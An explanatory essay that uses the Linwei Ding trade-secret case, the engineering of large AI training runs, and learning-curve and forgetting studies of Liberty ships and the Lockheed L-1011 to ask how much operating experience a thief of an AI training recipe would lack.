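# Learning Curves and Organizational Forgetting as Barriers to Copying Large-Scale AI Training

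## What a stolen training recipe leaves out

Companies train frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, on clusters of AI chips, now often tens of thousands, linked by a fast network so that they can work on one job. The recipe is the written part of the training method, including code, settings, data procedures and design documents. Operating experience is what an organization has learned by running large training jobs itself. A rival that steals the recipe does not acquire this experience with it. How hard developers and governments should work to keep recipes secret depends partly on how much that gap matters and how long it lasts. Much of the evidence comes from factories, where engineers and economists have long measured how production gets cheaper as an organization's total output grows (the learning curve) and how production skill fades over time (organizational forgetting).

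In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, of stealing documents about the computing infrastructure Google uses to train its AI models. Ding took more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In total, he copied 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, by the government's count in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

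The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. They cover the inner workings of the Tensor Processing Unit, an AI chip that Google designed, and the machines and systems Google builds from it. They also cover Google's machines for graphics processing units (GPUs), the more common kind of AI chip, which Google buys from another company. The remaining secrets concern a custom network card and the software that lets chips communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs. None of the categories covers training data or the settings of a particular model, so Ding had the part of a training recipe that concerns the hardware and the software that runs it.

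While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing AI clusters. According to the Department of Justice, he told potential investors several times that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In November 2023 he sent a company chat group a document that claimed experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding had worked on the platform's GPU software, so his pitch relied on both a set of documents and one engineer's share of Google's knowledge about running the system.

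The two sides' experts disagreed at trial about whether the documents would have been enough to copy Google's technology. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), prosecutor Molly Priedeman told jurors that government experts had testified that the papers let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that had taken Google over ten years. *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears* (Miller, 2026) reports that Steve Novak, an engineer who testified for the defence, granted that some of the information would be valuable to competitors but said that nobody could use it to copy Google's data-centre technology. Both sides could be right, because a stolen design can save years of design work and still leave its holder far from a working machine.

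The January verdict did not settle the matter, because theft of a trade secret does not require a successful copy. Ding's lawyer said that he never used the documents, and the indictment described no cluster that Zhisuan had built from them. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven counts of economic espionage for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but let the seven theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret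 theft*).

### How a training run works

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word or word fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more probable. The program repeats this over a very large body of data. Engineers watch the average error, called the loss, which should fall over the weeks or months of the run.

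Each update to the weights is one step. In rough outline, a step on a cluster starts when the program divides a batch of text among groups of chips. Each group holds a full copy of the model, spread over its chips because a frontier model does not fit in one chip's memory. Each group computes its predictions and then its gradient, which gives the direction in which every weight should move to reduce the error. The groups exchange their gradients over the network, average them, and apply the same average to every copy.

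This arrangement, called synchronous training, keeps all the copies identical. A group that went ahead alone would soon be computing gradients for a model that no longer matched the others. But the average needs a contribution from every group, so all the chips have to wait for the slowest one, and if a chip fails, the rest can't continue without it.

Meta had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days while training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance. Engineers can compare clusters of different sizes by their mean time between interruptions, which is the chip-hours of running divided by the number of interruptions. If every GPU ran throughout, Meta's cluster ran for about 21 million chip-hours, or some 51,000 per failure. At that rate, a single chip would run for an average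 of nearly six years between failures, but a cluster of 100,000 chips running in step would stop about every half hour.

Such a run would be impossible without checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the other numbers the training program needs to continue. After a failure, the job restarts from a checkpoint and repeats the steps that came after it. Saving more often reduces the repeated work, but *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, explains that the files are very large and the storage network is often slower than the one that links the chips. Restarting also takes time, because the software has to notice the failure and rebuild the connections among all the chips before it can load each chip's part of the checkpoint. Rebuilding the connections can take as long as 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs.

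Goodput is the share of a cluster's time or capacity left to advance the job after failures, restarts and repeated work. Meta kept effective training time above 90% for Llama 3, according to the survey *How Hard Is It to Train a Large Language Model*. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by engineers from Meta and other institutions, reports only 44% for synchronous training at around that scale, where each failure stalled the job for ten minutes. The engineers then changed the method so that only the group with the broken chip dropped out while the others kept training, which cut the stall to three minutes and raised effective training time to 80%. If stalls were the only loss, 44% would imply a failure about every 18 minutes, and three-minute stalls at that rate would leave 83% effective training time, close to the reported 80%.

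### Faults that stop, slow or corrupt a run

A fault that stops the job is easy to notice but can be hard to trace. Every chip waits for the others, so a fault in one causes the same stall across the cluster, and engineers or software must work out which machine to remove. According to *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating such failures, a wrong decision can restart the job on the same faulty machine, remove a healthy one, or restore a damaged state. All the chips reserved for the job sit idle in the meantime.

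Failure rates also vary considerably between sites. *SCOUT* cites a cluster of roughly 10,000 GPUs that had between 100 and 230 critical failures a week, while Llama 3's training had about 54 a week on more chips. Part of the difference may come from how failures were counted, since the first figure covers a whole cluster and the second a single job. Even so, a newcomer could not safely use another company's failure log to decide how many spare machines to keep or how often to save checkpoints.

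Other faults slow the run without stopping it. A chip or network link can work correctly but below its normal speed, and in synchronous training this slows everything else down. A production study cited in the same paper found that such faults made large jobs take 1.34 times as long on average. At that rate, a run planned for 60 days takes about 80.

The most awkward hardware fault is silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong result and raises no error. The step that averages updates across copies of the model then spreads the mistake to all of them. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues ran the same training on healthy machines and on defective ones that a cloud provider had pulled from service. The errors usually disturbed the computations only slightly, but some models still ended up with different weights than they would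 have had on healthy machines, and in some cases the loss jumped.

*LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent chip faults, reports that Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Both figures include only detected corruption, so the true rates may be higher.

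Catching silent data corruption takes some judgement, because a corrupted gradient can look like the harmless numerical noise that is normal in training. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) proposed a detector for suspicious updates that needs little computation, and found that recomputing the latest step repaired most of the harm. They tested it on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, about one three-hundredth the size of the largest Llama 3. If nobody notices the corruption in time, the newest checkpoint may already contain the damage, and going back to an older one throws away good work.

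### Where the recipe ends

If the loss suddenly jumps three weeks into a run, the cause could be a bad batch of text, a learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) that is too high for this stage, or a chip that has begun to compute wrongly. Depending on the cause, engineers can skip the batch, lower the learning rate, or find the faulty machine and return to a checkpoint from before the fault began. They can also wait, since some jumps pass by themselves. A good recipe lists these causes and remedies, but people who have seen forty such jumps on the same cluster also have a fair idea which cause is likely and how long it is safe to wait. Each hour of hesitation wastes an hour of the whole cluster's time.

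Organizations write down much of their operating experience in incident logs, alarm thresholds and programs that restart failed jobs automatically. A thief who copies those files gets some of that experience along with the recipe. Publication also spreads experience. Engineers learned by running a 100,000-GPU cluster that synchronous training wasted more than half of it, and anyone can now read their remedy. Economists call this kind of learning, which one organization gains from another's production, a spillover.

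Written lessons are less useful elsewhere when they depend on the setting where people learned them. An alarm threshold that works for one type of chip, building and network may be wrong for another. Much of what Ding copied described chips that Google designs for itself, and a company without those chips could use the documents only as a guide to making or adapting something else.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report, defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for instance in efficiency or performance. The definition covers ideas and their practical implementation, for pretraining, later stages of training and running the finished model. It excludes chips, raw datasets and trained weights. An insight can be as small as a trick one researcher explains to another over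 dinner, or as large as a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. The same recipe may exist as code, documents and knowledge in its developers' heads, and an adversary can target each.

A thief who takes a model's weights can run the model at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen recipe, by contrast, can improve every later model its holder trains, but that its value is limited by the holder's compute, data and engineering talent. An adversary short of these might still sell the recipe to someone better equipped or use it to close one particular gap. They don't list operating experience separately. It presumably falls under engineering talent, but a company could hire excellent engineers who had never kept ten thousand chips running for two months.

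They also chose not to estimate the effect of any particular theft, and left developers to judge which insights deserve protection. The two highest of their five security levels can require isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. A developer that expects a thief to need years to use its recipe has less reason to accept these measures than one that expects a few months. Even a delay of months matters, though. By their figures, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months among language models released between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a rival that took eight months to get a stolen recipe working would face competitors who by then needed half as much compute for the same result.

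### Learning curves and forgetting

Industrial economics has a standard way to put numbers on experience. In its simplest form the learning curve is

cost = a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of units an organization has produced so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how fast the organization learns. Cost can mean money, hours of labour or failures per unit. When N doubles, the ratio of the new unit cost to the old one is a(2N)^(−b) ÷ aN^(−b) = 2^(−b). This is called the progress ratio, and it is the same at every doubling, whether from the first unit to the second or from the thousandth to the two-thousandth.

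At a progress ratio of 80% (b = 0.32), a company that loses 100 hours to faults on its first large training run would lose 80 on its second, 64 on its fourth, about 51 on its eighth and about 41 on its sixteenth. A newcomer with the same recipe would also lose 100 hours on its first run, about two and a half times as many as a company on its sixteenth. But most of the improvement comes early, and by its fourth run the newcomer would lose 64.

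The unit to count in the formula is less obvious for AI training than for a shipyard. Even a leading developer has completed few training runs, but it has used a great many chip-hours, and one long run on a big cluster can double that total. The formula also assumes that later units are the same product as earlier ones, which is hardly true for a company that moves to a new chip and a cluster six times the size.

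A further assumption is that experience lasts. People leave, and procedures go out of date. To allow for this, economists replace N with an experience stock, in which older output counts for less:

this month's stock = r × last month's stock + last month's output

The retention rate r is the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. If r = 1, the stock equals cumulative output. Unit cost is calculated as before, with the stock in place of N. Researchers have measured r from production records, such as those of the American yards that built Liberty ships in the Second World War. If r is 0.95, for example, a company that stops producing for a year keeps 0.95^12, or 54%, of its stock. With the 80% progress ratio, its unit cost rises by about 22%.

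Forgetting also limits how much experience a company can accumulate. A company with a steady monthly output q adds q to its stock of experience each month and loses a fraction 1 − r of the existing stock. The stock stops growing when the gain equals the loss, at q ÷ (1 − r). With r = 0.95, that limit is 20 months' worth of output, however long the company has been in business. The faster skill fades, the less an early start matters relative to current output.

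### Delay or barrier

The claim that missing experience delays a rival is easily confused with the stronger claim that it stops one. On the weaker claim, a rival with the recipe, enough chips and enough data will get the recipe to work, but later than its owner would have. Testing this requires cases in which the dates of the theft and the first working copy are known, along with some idea of what else was holding the copier back. On the stronger claim, the rival never gets the recipe to work, or does so only once it is obsolete.

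Under the simple learning curve, inexperience can only delay a rival. Anyone who can pay for the expensive early units and keeps producing will eventually reach any given cost, and calculations of a rival's delay depend on how long that takes. *How Hard Is It to Train a Large Language Model*, a survey, describes difficulties that a determined organization also seems able to overcome through practice. It says that no single problem in pretraining is exceptionally hard and that hardware failures have mature engineering solutions. It attributes the difficulty to many moderately hard problems arising together, at a scale where mistakes cost millions.

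Adding forgetting to the formula makes a real barrier possible, though only for some rivals. If a company trains at a tenth of the leader's rate and forgets as fast as the leader does, its stock of experience levels off at a tenth of the leader's. With the 80% progress ratio, its unit cost settles at about twice the leader's. If a usable frontier run needs more experience than that, more years at the same rate won't help. The company has to train at a higher rate or get the missing experience from somebody who already has it.

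## Liberty ships: how shipyards learned and how much they forgot

How fast experience fades largely determines whether a rival that lacks it is only delayed or is shut out. The best-known measurements come from the American yards that built Liberty ships during the Second World War. These were plain cargo vessels that could each carry about 10,000 tons. Eighteen yards built about 2,700 of them between 1941 and 1945, many with workers who had never built a ship.

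Liberty ships are a good case for measuring learning because all the yards built nearly the same ship from shared plans, which makes labour hours per ship largely comparable across yards. The yards also started at different dates. A researcher can therefore compare a yard that had finished a hundred ships with one that had finished five in the same month of 1943, when steel shortages and wartime rules affected both. With data from only one factory, it is hard to tell whether costs fell because the factory had built more or because its suppliers and tools had improved over the same period.

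Early Liberty ships took about 230 days to build, and the average later fell to about 42. But a yard can build a ship in fewer days by putting more people on it, so economists look at hours of labour instead. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on the work of the physicist César Hidalgo, describes a chart on which the labour per ship fell about eightfold, from roughly 2,000 hours to 250. The unit must be thousands of hours, because thirty people work about 250 hours in a day. A yard that built 256 ships doubled its cumulative output eight times after its first ship, so an eightfold fall in labour would mean a progress ratio of 77%. If the chart runs from the slowest yard's first ship to the fastest yard's last, the typical yard improved less than that.

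According to the same essay, in 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the rise in output per hour to learning and ruled out economies of scale and new technology. Later economists have questioned how much of the gain came from learning and how long the learning lasted.

### Estimating a retention rate

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, tested whether a yard's old output really counts for as much as its new output. In simplified form, their model of a yard's monthly output is

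output = A × H^α × W^β × K^γ

H is the hours of labour the yard used that month, W is the number of shipways (the berths on which it assembled hulls), and K is its experience stock at the end of the previous month, which decays according to the retention rate r. A is a constant for each yard, and the exponents measure how strongly output responds to labour, shipways and experience. If a yard's stock doubles while its labour and shipways stay the same, its output grows by a factor of 2^γ and its hours per ton fall to 2^(−γ) of their previous level. So γ plays the same role as b in the simple learning curve.

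Economists can estimate r even if no yard shuts down. Suppose two yards each built 24 ships in the past year. One built one ship a month for six months and then three a month, while the other built three a month for six months and then one a month. If experience never fades, both have a stock of 24 and should need the same labour per ship. If yards lose a quarter of their experience each month, the yard that sped up has a stock of about 10.4 and the yard that slowed down has about 5.0. With an 80% progress ratio, the yard that slowed down then needs about 26% more labour per ship. If yards lose only 5% a month, it needs about 5% more. Economists look for the value of r that best fits such differences across all yards and months.

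Argote and colleagues found that knowledge depreciated rapidly and that cumulative output significantly overstated how long it lasted. Hidalgo, quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimate at a loss of about 15% to 25% a month, a retention rate between 0.75 and 0.85.

According to López and Suñé in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, Argote and colleagues allowed for hiring and firing in their model and concluded that neither contributed significantly to changes in productivity. The loss of trained workers therefore does not seem to explain the high estimate of forgetting. Forgetting by the workers who stayed is not a likely explanation either, since a welder who welds every day does not forget a quarter of the trade in a month. Some knowledge may have become obsolete as the yards changed their methods, or the estimate may have picked up something other than forgetting.

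López and Suñé suspected that earlier studies had missed the effect of turnover because too much time passed between observations. For 225 shifts, they followed a line of workers who cut salted codfish with high-speed saws. The equipment, layout and supervisors stayed the same throughout. About three permanent employees normally did the work, but during a busy period the company added temporary workers and others from elsewhere in the plant, bringing the line to between six and ten people. Productivity fell even though cumulative output kept growing, and López and Suñé attribute the drop to the newcomers' inexperience. If six beginners join three people who have each worked 100 shifts, the average experience drops from 100 shifts to 33, although nobody has forgotten anything. The average recovers as the beginners gain practice or leave. An organization that doubles its staff in a few months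 can expect the same temporary dip.

### What the monthly rate means for a newcomer

Small differences in a monthly rate compound quickly. In the table below, the middle column gives the share of its experience that a yard keeps if it builds nothing for a year. The last column gives the extra labour per ship that a newcomer needs at the end of its first year, compared with a yard that opened three years earlier and builds the same number of ships a month. The calculation uses an 80% progress ratio and gives the newcomer no head start from shared plans.

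| Experience lost each month | Left after a year without production | Newcomer's extra labour per ship after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 1% |
| 15% | 14% | 5% |
| 6% | 48% | 21% |
| 5% | 54% | 25% |
| 3% | 69% | 34% |
| none | 100% | 56% |

Fast forgetting hurts a yard that stops production but helps one that is behind. If yards forget 25% of what they know each month, the older yard's three-year lead gives it almost no advantage, whereas if they forget nothing, the newcomer still needs 56% more labour per ship after a year. The high estimate would therefore encourage a rival that could afford to produce as much as the leader, but discourage one that could afford only an occasional large project.

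### Why later estimates of forgetting are lower

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated the rate of forgetting using data built from primary sources at the National Archives. The new estimates were much smaller than the earlier ones, and Thompson concluded that the true rate may well be zero. Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3% to 6% a month and infers that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That inference doesn't allow for a rate of zero, and it holds only near the top of the range, since a yard losing 3% a month would still have 69% of its knowledge after a year.

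Estimates of forgetting at the same yards can differ this much because nobody observes forgetting directly. In the example of the two yards with 24 ships each, the evidence for forgetting is the higher labour per ship at the yard that slowed down. Anything else that makes a slowing yard less productive will look the same in the records.

One such cause, which Thompson could control for with richer data, was a change of product. Late in the war, some yards switched from Liberty ships to the Victory ship, a different design. During the changeover, a yard could lay off workers until it was ready, or move labour from building ships to rebuilding shipways and drydocks. For a while, the yard finished fewer ships per hour of work, just as its recent output of Liberty ships was falling. An economist who ignored the changeover would attribute the extra hours per ship to forgetting.

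The learning-curve formula can produce the same error. Suppose a yard has learned all it can by its fiftieth ship, and its hours then level off. The standard formula with r = 1 cannot fit this, because the stock keeps growing and the predicted hours keep falling. A lower r fits better because forgetting makes the stock level off too. The economist would then report a high rate of forgetting at a yard that had only run out of things to learn. Thompson also tried other forms of the curve.

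The effect of new equipment can also be mistaken for forgetting. A yard that installs better cranes builds more ships and uses less labour on each in the same months, so recent output seems to matter more than old output, as it would if the yard were forgetting. Economists have made a similar case about aircraft production. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes research that found a much smaller role for forgetting after allowing for causes such as parts shortages.

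Thompson's estimate deserves more weight than the original because it uses fuller records and accounts for more of these other causes. But it comes from yards that were building ships almost continuously. An estimate of zero means that old output was still as useful as new output while the yard kept working and most of its organization stayed in place. It is much weaker evidence about a yard that closes for a year and whose workers find other jobs. The middle column of the table has the same limit because it applies a rate estimated from working yards to an idle one.

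The rate of forgetting probably also varies with the kind of work. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* used seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm and found virtually no loss of knowledge. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, did find forgetting among ambulance companies and attributed it at least partly to a sizable decay in workers' skills. The difference may arise because engineers can consult the drawings from an old project, while ambulance crews have to act quickly and from memory. Hidalgo similarly argues that knowledge held by people fades faster than knowledge built into technology. Running a training cluster involves both kinds, since an engineer's sense of when to worry about a jump in the loss might fade but a program that restarts failed jobs will not.

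### How much of the gain was learning

The shipyards may also have gained less from experience than the fall in hours per ship suggests. Yards bought equipment throughout the war, and workers with better equipment need fewer hours per ship even if they have learned nothing. The number of shipways is only a rough measure of that equipment, because a yard can add cranes, welding machines and assembly areas without adding shipways.

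Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, collected records of the yards' investment from the National Archives and found that accounting for this investment appreciably changed estimates of the learning rate. Records of the ships' condition also showed that the yards had achieved part of the measured gain by sacrificing quality.

An earlier draft of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* argued that several assumptions behind the learning explanation were mistaken. It focused on Calship, one of the largest yards in the programme. Output per worker there rose along with capital per worker, while quality fell, in that ships became more likely to develop fractures serious enough to threaten their crews' lives. The published paper makes the more cautious claim that the estimates are sensitive to the data on capital, which leaves room for a good deal of real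 learning.

Counting the effect of better equipment as experience exaggerates the part of the leader's advantage that money cannot buy, since a newcomer can buy cranes if it has the money and somebody will sell them. Suppose equipment accounted for half of the proportional fall in labour hours at each doubling of cumulative output. If the apparent progress ratio were 80%, the ratio for learning alone would be about 89%. A newcomer with equally good equipment would then need about 1.6 times as much labour on its first ship as an established yard needed on its sixteenth, rather than the 2.4 times implied by the uncorrected curve.

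The fractures also matter because hours per ship is a good measure of experience only if the ships are equally good, and building from the same plans did not guarantee that. A training cluster could show the same false progress if its operators cut back their checks for silent data corruption. Goodput would rise because the job stopped less often, but some of the computation counted as useful would be wrong.

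### Starting ahead, then learning alone

By 1943 a new yard could use plans from which other yards had already built hundreds of ships. Argote and colleagues found that yards that began later were more productive than those that began early, which is some evidence that they benefited from this earlier production. Once a yard was producing, however, it no longer appeared to gain from what other yards were learning.

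Of the shipyard findings, this one comes closest to the position of a rival with a stolen recipe. The thief gets, all at once, whatever the owner had written down by the date of the theft, and can avoid many of the owner's early mistakes. After that, the owner's engineers keep learning, but the stolen copy doesn't change. If training resembles shipbuilding in this respect, theft spares a rival some of the early and most expensive learning, but the rival has to learn the rest through its own training runs.

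How much time this saves depends on the form of the head start. Suppose an early yard's first ship takes 100 units of labour, a late yard's first ship takes 64, and both yards then learn at an 80% progress ratio. The early yard will need 41 units for its sixteenth ship. If the late yard has in effect inherited the experience of three ships, its first ship counts as its fourth, and it will reach 41 units with its thirteenth. If better plans instead cut the labour on every ship by 36%, it will reach 41 units with its fourth. The head start saves three ships in the first case and twelve in the second, and the evidence that late yards began ahead is compatible with both.

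The late yards also had help that a thief would lack. They belonged to a single government programme, some of their owners already ran other yards, and experienced managers could move to a new site to set it up. Late yards could also open with equipment that older yards had acquired gradually, so part of their better start may have come from equipment rather than knowledge. Anyone judging by these yards would therefore probably overestimate how much documents alone can do for a newcomer.

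Other evidence suggests that yards kept learning from one another. Using a new data set on wartime shipbuilding, Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, found that spillovers raised productivity substantially, perhaps by more than the yards' own experience did. But they found that the effect of one yard's learning on another was small. They measured it with a parameter, θ (theta), taken from the economist Michael Spence. It is 0 if a yard learns nothing from a ship built elsewhere and 1 if it learns as much as from a ship of its own.

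These results are compatible because there were many yards to learn from. If, for illustration, θ were 0.1 and there were eighteen equal yards, then each time every yard finished a ship, a given yard would gain one unit of experience from its own work and 1.7 units from the other seventeen. Most of its learning would come from other yards, but only 0.1 units from each. Effects that small are hard to detect in noisy monthly records, which may be why Argote and colleagues found no benefit from other yards after production began.

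If many developers in a field publish their methods and hire each other's staff, a company that steals a recipe could likewise keep learning from all of them after the theft. It would learn much less if it depended on a single victim. If θ were 0.1 and the company could still observe the victim's work, it would learn as much from ten of the victim's training runs as from one of its own. If the victim shut it out completely, it would learn nothing more from those runs.

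## The Lockheed L-1011: when output falls and the model changes

The Liberty yards worked with hardly a pause and mostly on one design. Lockheed faced both a slump in orders and a change of product while building the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, from 1970 to 1984. It recorded the labour that went into each aircraft.

The learning curve came from aircraft production. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, plotted the cost of aeroplanes against their place in the production sequence on logarithmic scales and got a straight line. According to Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, the main study of the L-1011, Wright's results persuaded engineers to adopt a progress ratio of 80% as a standard. The results rested on little data, for Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, counts fewer than 150 aeroplanes in one of Wright's cases and fewer than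 40 in another.

Wright thought costs fell partly because workers became more proficient. He also credited fewer interruptions from design changes, set-up time spread over more aeroplanes, and better tooling that let less skilled people do the work. Mishina points out that these are almost the same reasons Adam Smith gave for the efficiency of large-scale production. In a growing factory, the rate of output and cumulative output rise together, so it is hard to tell which lowers the cost. At Lockheed, however, the rate of output fell sharply and then recovered while cumulative output kept growing.

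### Labour falls, then rises

Benkard obtained direct labour hours for 238 of the 250 L-1011s. The hours cover parts production, assembly and flight tests in California, but not large pieces such as the wings, which Lockheed subcontracted. Demand for air travel was volatile in the 1970s, and McDonnell Douglas was selling a very similar airliner, the DC-10. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year.

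At first, labour per aircraft fell much as Wright would have expected, by 30% with each doubling of cumulative output. The 112th aircraft, built in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Labour per aircraft then rose to another peak at the 181st, which Lockheed completed in March 1980. The simple learning curve cannot produce such a rise with any progress ratio below 100%, because cumulative output never falls.

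Benkard therefore let experience fade, using the same kind of experience stock as the shipyard studies, and also allowed for a change of product. In 1978 Lockheed began building the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment. The three earlier versions shared one fuselage and differed mainly in accessories, so Benkard treated them as a single product. The stock of experience for building a -500 is then

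this month's stock = r × last month's stock + last month's output of -500s + c × last month's output of earlier versions

Here r is the retention rate, and c is the share of experience that carries over from one product to the other. The stock for the earlier versions works the same way, and each -500 produced adds c to it.

The table compares this formula with simpler ones. Its last column gives the share of the variation in the logarithm of labour that each formula leaves unexplained. This share is only a rough measure of fit for estimates of this kind.

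| Formula | Fall in labour when experience doubles | Monthly retention | Carry-over | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning curve | 18% | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 45% |
| With forgetting | 36% | 95% | 100% (assumed) | 9% |
| With forgetting and partial carry-over | 36% | 96% | 70% | 7% |

If 96% of the stock of experience carries over each month, about 61% remains after a year. This is much slower forgetting than in the original Liberty ship estimates, where 75% to 85% carried over each month, but it is still fast for a company that never stopped building the aircraft. The 36% learning rate is not comparable to Wright's 20%, because with forgetting, a company that builds at a steady rate accumulates at most 25 months' worth of output. After that, it can double its experience only by doubling its rate of production.

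These effects would have been hard to detect if production had been steadier. Benkard gives the example of a factory whose records fit 20% learning with no forgetting about as well as 25% learning with 5% forgetting. Most earlier aircraft studies used military programmes, where production was usually smooth, so they were unlikely to detect any forgetting that occurred.

The 70% carry-over surprised Benkard, since the two models were similar and Lockheed built them in the same plants. At that rate, the first -500 needed about 25% more labour than another aircraft of the older model would have. If Lockheed had then split its output evenly between the two, each would have continued to need about 11% more labour than if Lockheed had built only one model. The carry-over estimate is less precise than the retention rate, with a standard error of 7 percentage points, and it rose as high as 79% when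 Benkard added other variables.

Benkard also used the formula to simulate other production histories. At a steady 20 aircraft a year, dropping the -500 would have reduced average labour per aircraft by only 3%, partly because few of the aircraft were -500s. Building only the remaining version at 40 a year, and so finishing the programme in half the time, would have saved a further 13%. The faster schedule would have saved labour because less experience would have faded before Lockheed could use it.

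### Ruling out other causes

The second peak in labour per aircraft came when output had recovered. If Lockheed had simply kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump, the peak should have come when output was lowest. Economies of scale don't fit the later years either, because higher output went with less labour per aircraft in the first half of the programme but more in the second.

Benkard also tested scale by adding the rate of production to the formula. This improved the simple learning curve only a little, and it had almost no effect once the formula included forgetting. Scale matters more in some other programmes. In *Should a Production Rate Variable Be Included in Military Aircraft Learning Curves?*, Ahern, Ritschel and colleagues compared 68 US Air Force programmes and found that including the production rate cut the typical prediction error by about 10% on average.

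Lockheed might have used more labour when materials became expensive, or less when wages rose, so Benkard controlled for wages and the prices of aluminium and oil. In the simple learning curve, higher wages seemed to make Lockheed use much more labour, which makes little economic sense. Once the formula included forgetting, the effects of wages and materials prices were no longer distinguishable from zero, and the retention rate stayed at about 95%.

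A harder problem is that high labour requirements might cause low output. If an aircraft is hard to build, the company may raise its price or slow the line, and an economist could mistake the resulting fall in output for the cause of the trouble. To avoid this, Benkard used changes in output that he could predict from outside conditions, such as world economic growth and the oil price. A recession reduces airlines' orders but doesn't directly make an aircraft harder to assemble. All the estimates with forgetting in the table use this method.

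A simple learning curve fitted nearly as well as forgetting when Benkard added the rate of production and a fixed penalty for every aircraft built after the -500 arrived. Both models left about 7% of the variation unexplained. The case for forgetting depends on timing. A fixed penalty can't explain why labour started to rise before the -500 appeared. It also can't explain why the -500 itself took more and more labour for about two years after its introduction, although the number of products had not changed and output was growing.

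### Layoffs and seniority rules

Benkard's preferred explanation for the forgetting is that Lockheed's experience was largely in its workers, and the company kept losing or moving them. It laid people off when orders fell and often could not rehire them when orders recovered, so it had to train new ones.

A union agreement on seniority spread the disruption further. When a job opened up, Lockheed had to fill it from its existing staff where possible, even if the person needed retraining. It then had to fill that person's old job the same way, so one opening could move as many as ten people. In a layoff, senior workers could take the jobs of junior ones, who could in turn displace others. An employee with ten years at the company might therefore be new to the task. Individual workers could also forget how to do a task, because a single assembly might take four weeks and, at low output, some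 tasks came up only rarely.

Benkard could not determine how much each of these causes contributed, because the records covered labour per aircraft but not who did the work. Boeing's wartime plant in Seattle gives reason to doubt that experience is always lost when workers leave. Mishina studied how the plant cut the labour in each B-17 bomber from about 143,000 hours in September 1941 to 15,000 in August 1944. Turnover was high throughout, and many of the people who achieved the best results had only a year or two of factory experience.

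Mishina attributes the gain mainly to the production system. For example, better tooling made parts more interchangeable, so assembly crews spent less time correcting them. The average time an aircraft spent in the plant fell from about a month and a half in late 1942 to half a month in 1944. A company whose learning is built into its production system can lose many of its workers and keep most of what it has learned, and a competitor that hires a few of them will gain less than it hoped.

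The B-17 records also contain a rise in labour that forgetting cannot explain. From August to December 1944, as Boeing cut back production and began converting the plant to another bomber, labour per aircraft rose by 39%. At Benkard's rates of learning and forgetting, four months without production would have added only about 11%. The cutback or the conversion must have disrupted the work in some other way, and something similar could have happened at Lockheed.

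### Strikes and missing parts

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski argue in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* (2012) that earlier studies overstated forgetting because they omitted causes of this kind. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, analysing the costs of its MD-80 airliner, so they knew what had gone wrong on the production line and when.

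Kleiner and his co-authors first compared costs before and after strikes on the MD-80 and the L-1011. Regular workers may get out of practice during a strike, but the supervisors and managers who replace them on the line keep their knowledge fresh. Clement reports that costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to normal. The researchers took this as a sign that individual workers had forgotten a little while the organization had forgotten almost nothing.

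The size of the increase undermines Benkard's estimate less than it seems to, because with 4% of experience fading each month, a three-month halt would raise labour by only about 8%. The quick recovery is harder to reconcile with the estimate, since on Benkard's figures about half of that increase should remain 17 months later. But a strike is a less severe test of forgetting than a slump, because strikers return to their old jobs together, whereas a layoff followed by seniority moves leaves many people doing work that is new to them.

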